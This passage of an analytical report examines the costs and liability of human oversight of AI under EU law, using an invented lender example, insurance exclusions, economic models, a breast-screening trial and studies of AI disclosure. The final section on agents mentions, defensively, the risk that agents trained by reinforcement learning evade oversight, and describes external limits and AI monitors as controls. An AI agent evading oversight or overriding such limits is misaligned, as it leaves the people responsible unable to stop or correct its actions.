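These physicians were more lenient than laypeople overall. They rated a doctor who gave the unusual dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it, but the AI's agreement made no statistically significant difference for the standard dose. A German doctor who departs from standard care may therefore be better protected if the AI recommended doing so, while one who gives standard care against the AI's advice faces less risk.

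The physicians judged a single invented case, there were fewer of them than the researchers had wanted, and they may have had less forensic experience than court experts. There appears to be no experiment with professional judges in Europe, and none in which European participants compare supervised with unsupervised AI. For loan refusals and chatbots, a company has to rely on the law and the few decided cases.

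### What insurers exclude

Insurance can determine who bears the cost of a lender's liability, but not whether the lender is liable. Insurers are well placed to reward oversight because they could charge less if they expected it to prevent claims. However, the most visible recent change in insurance has been away from rewarding oversight.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk unit that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) to a general liability policy to remove cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, if the injury arises out of generative AI. A broader form also excludes bodily injury and property damage, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

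The one-page form contains no exception for output that a person has reviewed. A loan officer might ask AI to draft a letter, read it and send it without noticing that it wrongly describes a builder as insolvent. The insurer could argue that the builder's claim arises out of generative AI, however carefully the officer read the draft.

Its definition covers machine-learning systems able to "create content or responses", which clearly includes a chatbot. A system that only produces credit scores is less clearly covered, but an insurer could argue that a score is a response. This distinction may matter little for a refused applicant's claim, because general liability policies mostly do not cover purely financial loss. The lender would need professional indemnity insurance for such losses, and should check that policy separately.

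It is too early to know how far the exclusions will spread. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that insurers' use of them might not become clear until policies came up for renewal, although one interviewee expected most types of cover to include some version of them soon. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, from the Australian trade press, describes the office's templates as influential worldwide. But German insurers usually start from their own association's model terms, so a German lender cannot assume its policy contains the American wording.

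*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models mathematically how such insurance exclusions could affect promises about oversight. A provider can back its claim that capable people oversee the AI by promising to pay a client more than the client's loss if those people fail. The promise is credible only if the provider has the money, and without insurance it must rely on its own capital. In the model, a long and severe enough loss of cover can lead courts to enforce only ordinary compensation, even after cover returns. This result is theoretical and does not describe how any court has behaved.

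Some insurers offer cover specifically for AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are defining AI cover more clearly, though more often by excluding it than by granting it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, after assessing how well each system works. A lender could give an insurer similar evidence about its officers. If tests show that their review cuts wrong decisions from 20 to 11 per 1,000 applications, the insurer has a reason to charge less.

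The American forms do not show what a European insurer would charge for supervised AI. The lender can ask for quotes with and without human review, and ask whether the review would be a condition of cover. Such a condition can be risky because, under § 28 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, a policy can allow the insurer to refuse payment if the customer deliberately breaches an obligation, or to reduce it if the breach was grossly negligent. The insurer must still pay to the extent that the customer proves the breach made no difference, unless the customer acted fraudulently. If a lender promises its insurer a careful check of every refusal but gives its officers a hundred seconds per file, it could have to pay some or all of a claim itself.

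## What oversight and disclosure cost in lost automation

Careful review takes working hours, and companies often buy the software to save those hours. In *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, McClune (2026) expresses the usual hope that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". Whether it does depends on how often the software is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and what the company would owe for the errors the reviewer misses.

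### When review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI system makes an error, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of reviewing one case. *L*₀ is the average amount the company can expect to owe for an error if nobody reviewed the case, and *L*₁ is the average for an error that a reviewer missed. Both allow for the many victims who never sue.

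Without review, the company expects to owe *pL*₀ per case. With review, only the missed errors remain, so it expects to owe *p*(1 − *d*)*L*₁. Review pays for itself when the difference exceeds its cost:

*p*[*L*₀ − (1 − *d*)*L*₁] > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the lender's software gets 2% of applications wrong and an unreviewed error costs the lender €500 on average. Without review, the expected cost of errors is €10 per application. A review takes a loan officer about six minutes, which costs €4 at €40 an hour.

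| Expected liability per missed error (*L*₁) | Share of errors caught (*d*) | Liability saved per case | Gain after paying for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | 60% | €6.00 | €2.00 |
| €500 | 30% | €3.00 | −€1.00 |
| €200 | 0% | €6.00 | €2.00 |
| €200 | 60% | €8.40 | €4.40 |

In the first two rows, the lender owes the same for a missed error as it would without a reviewer. Review then saves the lender money only if officers catch more than 40% of the errors. A provider facing a product liability claim is in roughly this position, because a reviewer's mistake does not reduce what the provider owes the victim.

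The last two rows assume that courts are lenient whenever someone has reviewed the case. The lender then gains €2 per application even when the officers catch no errors, the same gain as in the first row, where they caught 60% of them. The applicants are no better off than they would be without the review.

Leniency also weakens the lender's incentive to improve the review. Raising the catch rate from zero to 60% saves the lender €6 per case when *L*₁ is €500, but only €2.40 when it is €200. If a quick click on "confirm" costs 50 cents and catches nothing, the lender gains €5.50 per case from clicking but only €4.40 from careful review. Courts can avoid rewarding such clicks by asking what the reviewer could realistically have caught, much as the Amsterdam court did when it refused to accept Uber's largely symbolic review.

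The formula leaves out the correct recommendations that officers overturn. If officers overturned 1% of correct recommendations, at a cost of €500 each, this would add €4.90 per application and offset most of the €6 saving.

The formula also measures the lender's liability rather than the harm to victims. Suppose each error costs its victim €2,000, but the lender pays for only a quarter of that. Officers who catch 30% of the errors prevent €12 of harm per application at a cost of €4, but they save the lender only €3, so it has no financial reason to employ them. Mandatory oversight makes the most sense in cases like this. Once oversight is mandatory, the lender must also account for possible fines, which can be imposed for inadequate oversight even when the software's decisions were right.

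### Who should pay when AI hallucinates

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, an economics working paper, built a model of whether liability should fall on the company that develops an AI system or on the professional who uses it. They call the second party the "operator", which corresponds to the deployer here. The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the system more reliable, which customers cannot observe, and sets a price.
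2. The deployer, for example an engineer designing a bridge, decides whether to buy the system. If it does, the system recommends either going ahead with a design or playing safe.
3. The deployer can pay to check the recommendation. The check finds some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.
4. The deployer goes ahead or plays safe. Going ahead earns money, but if the design is bad it causes other people more harm than it earned, and also damages the deployer's reputation.

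When the system hallucinates, its recommendation is right by chance half the time. Both companies can pay full compensation. In the main version of the model, the activity is risky enough that nobody should go ahead without favourable advice.

If the deployer is liable, it bears the full cost of a bad decision, so it checks the AI exactly when a check is worth the money. But the provider then owes nothing, and because customers won't pay extra for reliability they cannot see, it spends nothing on improving the AI beyond what freely available technology offers. If the provider is liable, it invests in reliability, but the deployer may stop checking because it can pass the cost of following bad advice on to the provider.

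De Chiara and colleagues conclude that deployer liability can produce the better overall result only if it leads the deployer to check the AI. If the deployer would not check even when liable, holding it liable just removes the provider's reason to improve the system.

The thresholds in the table are calculated from the paper's numerical example, in which going ahead without advice causes harm 30% of the time and a check finds 80% of hallucinations.

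| How often the system is reliable before the provider invests | What a liable deployer does | Whose liability gives the better result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 14% | Does not use the AI | No difference |
| 14% to 65% | Uses it and checks favourable advice | The deployer's |
| 65% to 89% | Uses it and checks favourable advice | The provider's |
| More than 89% | Follows it without checking | The provider's |

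Between 65% and 89%, checking is still useful, but the provider's investment is worth more. The exact percentages mean little outside the example, but the case for making the provider pay generally grows stronger as the technology improves and human checks add less.

De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule under which the deployer is liable unless it checked the AI, in which case the provider pays. The usual advice about oversight implies a similar rule. This rule leads to too much checking. For low-risk activities, the deployer would go ahead whatever the check showed, so it checks only to pass on the liability. The deployer stays liable if it goes ahead after the check finds a hallucination, so it gains only from the errors the check misses.

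With a 2% chance of €500 in harm and a check that costs €4, checking would save money under this rule only if it found fewer than 60% of the errors. A check that found 70% would lose money. The lenient courts in the loan example create a milder version of this incentive to use less effective checks.

If the provider is liable and expects better reviewers at the deployer to catch more hallucinations, it may spend less on preventing them, even where spending more would be worthwhile overall. In the model, part of this problem would be solved if customers could observe a system's reliability. They would then pay for it, and holding the deployer liable would give both companies the right incentives. This is a good reason to tell deployers about measured error rates, which is a separate form of disclosure from notices to end users.

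Under EU law both parties can be liable at once, whereas the model places liability on only one of them. The model also omits contracts that shift the cost between them and the possibility of bankruptcy.

### What the Commission expected oversight to cost

The best-known official estimate dates from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the yearly cost of human oversight at €5,000 to €8,000 per AI system for the company using it, which the Commission equated with about a tenth of a full-time job. Providers faced a separate one-off compliance cost of €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification where required.

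DataGuidance reports that the study behind these figures estimated the total compliance cost for an average AI product at about €30,000 a year, or 17% of the investment in it. Human oversight accounted for roughly a quarter of that total. The estimate assumed that companies were not already doing any of the required work, so it is closer to an upper limit than a prediction.

The oversight estimate looks low for the lender, though. A tenth of a full-time job is about 165 hours a year, or 50 seconds for each of the 12,000 applications. That is half the time that already looked suspiciously short in an officer's log. If the officer reviews only the 2,400 applications that the software recommends refusing, each gets about four minutes. At €4 per review, reviewing every application would cost €48,000 a year, and reviewing only the recommended refusals would cost €9,600.

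The Commission's estimate is therefore plausible for selective review but not for full review of a busy system. It was an average over very different kinds of AI, and the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave an early version of the assessment a negative opinion. It also excludes the cost of delay. For example, a loan applicant who has to wait until Monday for a loan officer may accept a rival's offer on Saturday.

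### Fewer readings and more cancers found

Companies can sometimes cut human review without getting worse results. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two arrangements between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, AI software scored the scans for risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk.

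*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the number of cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the rates of missed cancer.

| Result | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
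| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the trial, radiologists working with AI did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no significant increase in false alarms. For cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, the trial was designed to show only that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The difference in the number of those cancers could be due to chance.

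Radiologists still read every scan in the trial, on average about 1.15 times with AI and 2.07 times without it, so the trial does not show that screening works without them. It also did not separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the risk scores. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* cites a Danish programme in which AI cut the reading workload by 33.5% while radiologists found one more cancer per 1,000 women. It adds that such gains depend on the software and on how a clinic fits it into its workflow.

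A trial like this affects both harm and liability for a hospital. Suppose only one radiologist read a woman's scan, and she turns out to have had cancer. Her lawyer will argue that a second radiologist would have seen it. The hospital can answer that the arrangement it chose caught a larger share of cancers than two radiologists did in a trial of a hundred thousand women. That is strong evidence of due care if the hospital uses comparable software in a comparable way.

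A lender cannot easily produce the same kind of evidence. The Swedish researchers could find out which women later developed cancer, but a lender has no such follow-up on the people it refused, so it would have to rely on planted errors.

### What disclosure does to trust and sales

A disclosure notice costs a company almost nothing to display, but it can put customers off. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff when customers were not told it was a chatbot, but telling them before the conversation reduced purchases by 79.7%.

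Luo and colleagues found that revealing the chatbot later in the call reduced the damage. Companies in the EU can't do this, because Article 50 of the AI Act requires the notice no later than the first contact. The same rule prevents the lender from using an undisclosed chatbot, so it has to measure its loss from complying by comparing a disclosed chatbot with an employee. The fall of almost 80% doesn't measure that loss, because it compares a disclosed chatbot with an undisclosed one.

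A more recent experiment found a much smaller effect. In automated calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform, disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the response rate by about 11% (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*). This may be because people have become more used to chatbots since 2019, or because answering a call about a delivery is a smaller commitment than buying something, so the difference does not prove that the effect is weakening over time.

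Disclosure can even increase enquiries while reducing sales. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports an experiment with 152,634 users of an Asian website that sells cars for about $62,000 on average. Some users saw a summary of customer reviews that listed a car's strengths and weaknesses. Summaries labelled "AI-Generated" led to 2,164 requests for a dealer appointment, compared with 1,752 for unlabelled summaries in a group of similar size. But the group that saw the label made only 38 purchases, compared with 70 in the unlabelled group.

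Choi and colleagues suggest that the label made the whole summary more credible, including the weaknesses, which mattered more to people when they were about to pay. Purchases did not fall when the labelled summary mentioned only strengths. A lender should still be wary of leaving out a product's known drawbacks, since this can be a misleading omission under EU consumer law. The lender may not need the label anyway, because Article 50 probably does not require a visible label on a summary of product reviews.

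Research on trust mostly agrees with the research on sales. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students' trust in a professor who graded with AI fell by 16%, and clients' trust in graphic designers who used it fell by 20%. Familiarity with AI did not remove the effect. A newer paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, reports the same pattern in another experiment and a replication.

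Disclosing AI use sometimes reduces trust only slightly, or not at all. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower if they believed AI had been involved, and that several attempts to prevent this failed. But ratings fell by only 6.2% on average across 16 experiments, according to a magazine account, *The authenticity penalty*. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026) tested disclosures with different levels of detail on 40 news readers and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. Evidence from most EU countries is missing. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of Denmark and Romania, notes that the experiments it reviewed used only American, Dutch and British participants.

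The University of Arizona also reports that people lost even more trust when someone else exposed the use of AI than when it was disclosed voluntarily. A lender that hides its use of a chatbot therefore risks a worse reputation as well as a fine. Exposure is fairly likely because many customers share screenshots of odd answers.

A notice that doesn't reduce sales may still fail to protect anyone. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two invented index funds, one of which was plainly worse. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of good choices by almost 30 percentage points. Its influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided the chatbot and had an interest in their choice. If the lender's chatbot recommends an unsuitable loan, telling the customer that the lender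 earns money from it will probably not stop them from taking it.

### Reviewing some cases and not others

The break-even formula applies to groups of cases as well as to a whole system. If a missed error costs €500 and officers catch 60% of errors, a €4 review saves more than it costs in any group where the software is wrong more than about 1.3% of the time. The lender should therefore find out which groups exceed that rate.

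Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 applications a month and gets 20 of them wrong. The lender flags 250 files that look unusual, for example because the income does not fit the applicant's job, and these contain 15 of the errors.

| Files reviewed | Cost of review | Liability saved | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 | €2,000 |
| The 250 flagged files | €1,000 | €4,500 | €3,500 |
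| The other 750 | €3,000 | €1,500 | −€1,500 |

Review by risk earns the lender more than full review, but it misses three errors a month that officers would otherwise have caught. It works only if the flags find the errors. The software's own confidence score is a poor guide, because software that reads €4,200 as €420 may still give that reading a high score. Comparing the figure with the applicant's bank statements would be a better guide.

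Random sampling is cheaper still. It finds few individual errors, but it can reveal a fault in the software, which the lender can then correct for everyone. If the lender checks 50 random files a month for €200, there is a 64% chance that the sample contains at least one error, and a 45% chance that an officer who catches 60% of errors notices one. With 150 files, the chance that the officer notices one rises to 84%. Sampling also finds errors in files that nobody thought to flag.

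The last option is to let the software decide and have a person review the decision if the applicant objects. The lender pays only for the reviews applicants request, but few will object unless the refusal letter gives them reason to suspect a mistake.

The cheapest arrangement may not be lawful, because different duties require a person at different moments.

| Arrangement | Does it take refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR? | Other duties it can help to satisfy |
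|---|---|---|
| A person decides every application | Yes, if the review is genuine | Oversight under the AI Act |
| A person decides every refusal | Yes, if the review is genuine | Oversight under the AI Act |
| A person decides flagged files only | Only for the flagged files | Oversight and monitoring under the AI Act |
| A person checks a random sample afterwards | No | Monitoring under the AI Act; accuracy under the GDPR |
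| A person reconsiders a case on request | No | Human intervention under the GDPR's contract and consent exceptions; human review under the Consumer Credit Directive |

It makes sense for the lender to start by having an officer decide every recommended refusal. This costs €800 a month for 200 refusals and covers the decisions most likely to lead to claims. The lender can then have an officer check a small random sample of approvals, and let applicants ask an officer to reconsider a decision. Few applicants will sue over an approval, but approvals may also count as automated decisions because they create a contract, so the lender still needs an exception for them.

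The AI Act leaves more room for automation than the GDPR because it does not generally fix the share of cases a person must review. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, so checking only a sample of matches is not enough.

In a fault-based claim, a lender that can show its error rates for flagged and unflagged files can better explain why it did not review a particular file than a lender that ran out of staff. But a court may weigh the harm to an applicant differently than the lender did, particularly if the lender counted only what it expected to pay.

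### Agents that act faster than people can check

People cannot review each step when an AI agent carries out long chains of actions. A person who spends 100 seconds on each action can check 36 an hour, while an agent that answers emails, changes orders and issues refunds may perform thousands of actions in that time. Nannini and colleagues describe a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps without it. They found that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

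The Commission's advisers are beginning to favour concentrating oversight where mistakes are serious or permanent. On 16 November 2026, two groups that advise it on science and ethics published a joint statement on the next phase of AI, calling for stronger testing, oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The statement is not law, but a claimant could cite it as evidence of what careful companies were expected to know.

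One sensible way to divide an agent's work is by whether each action can be reversed. The lender can let its agent draft replies and sort documents, and check a sample later. A person should approve any refusal, loan payout or deletion of a customer's file before it happens. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it can reach and the people it affects. Deciding which actions need approval requires that inventory.

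Automatic limits give people time to step in. Suppose a faulty agent wrongly refunds €50 to each of 1,000 customers an hour. If an employee checks the log once a day, the lender could lose €1.2 million before anyone notices. With a limit of 100 refunds an hour and an hourly check, it would lose €5,000. The limit must sit outside the AI model, for example in the payment system, so that the agent cannot override it. Nannini and colleagues warn that training an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, creates a risk that the agent will evade oversight.

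A stop button prevents an agent's next action but does not recall an email it has sent or recover a payment it has made. A short delay before an action takes effect may be more useful, because the employee can still cancel it. The delay slows the work somewhat, but the lender can limit it to actions that would be hard to undo.

A company can also use a second AI system to monitor the first and alert a person to suspicious actions. This makes large volumes manageable and may prevent a lot of harm. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by natural persons, and under the GDPR a refusal is still a solely automated decision if a second AI system confirms it and no person does. The company therefore still needs a loan officer, though the second system can help select which cases the officer reviews.
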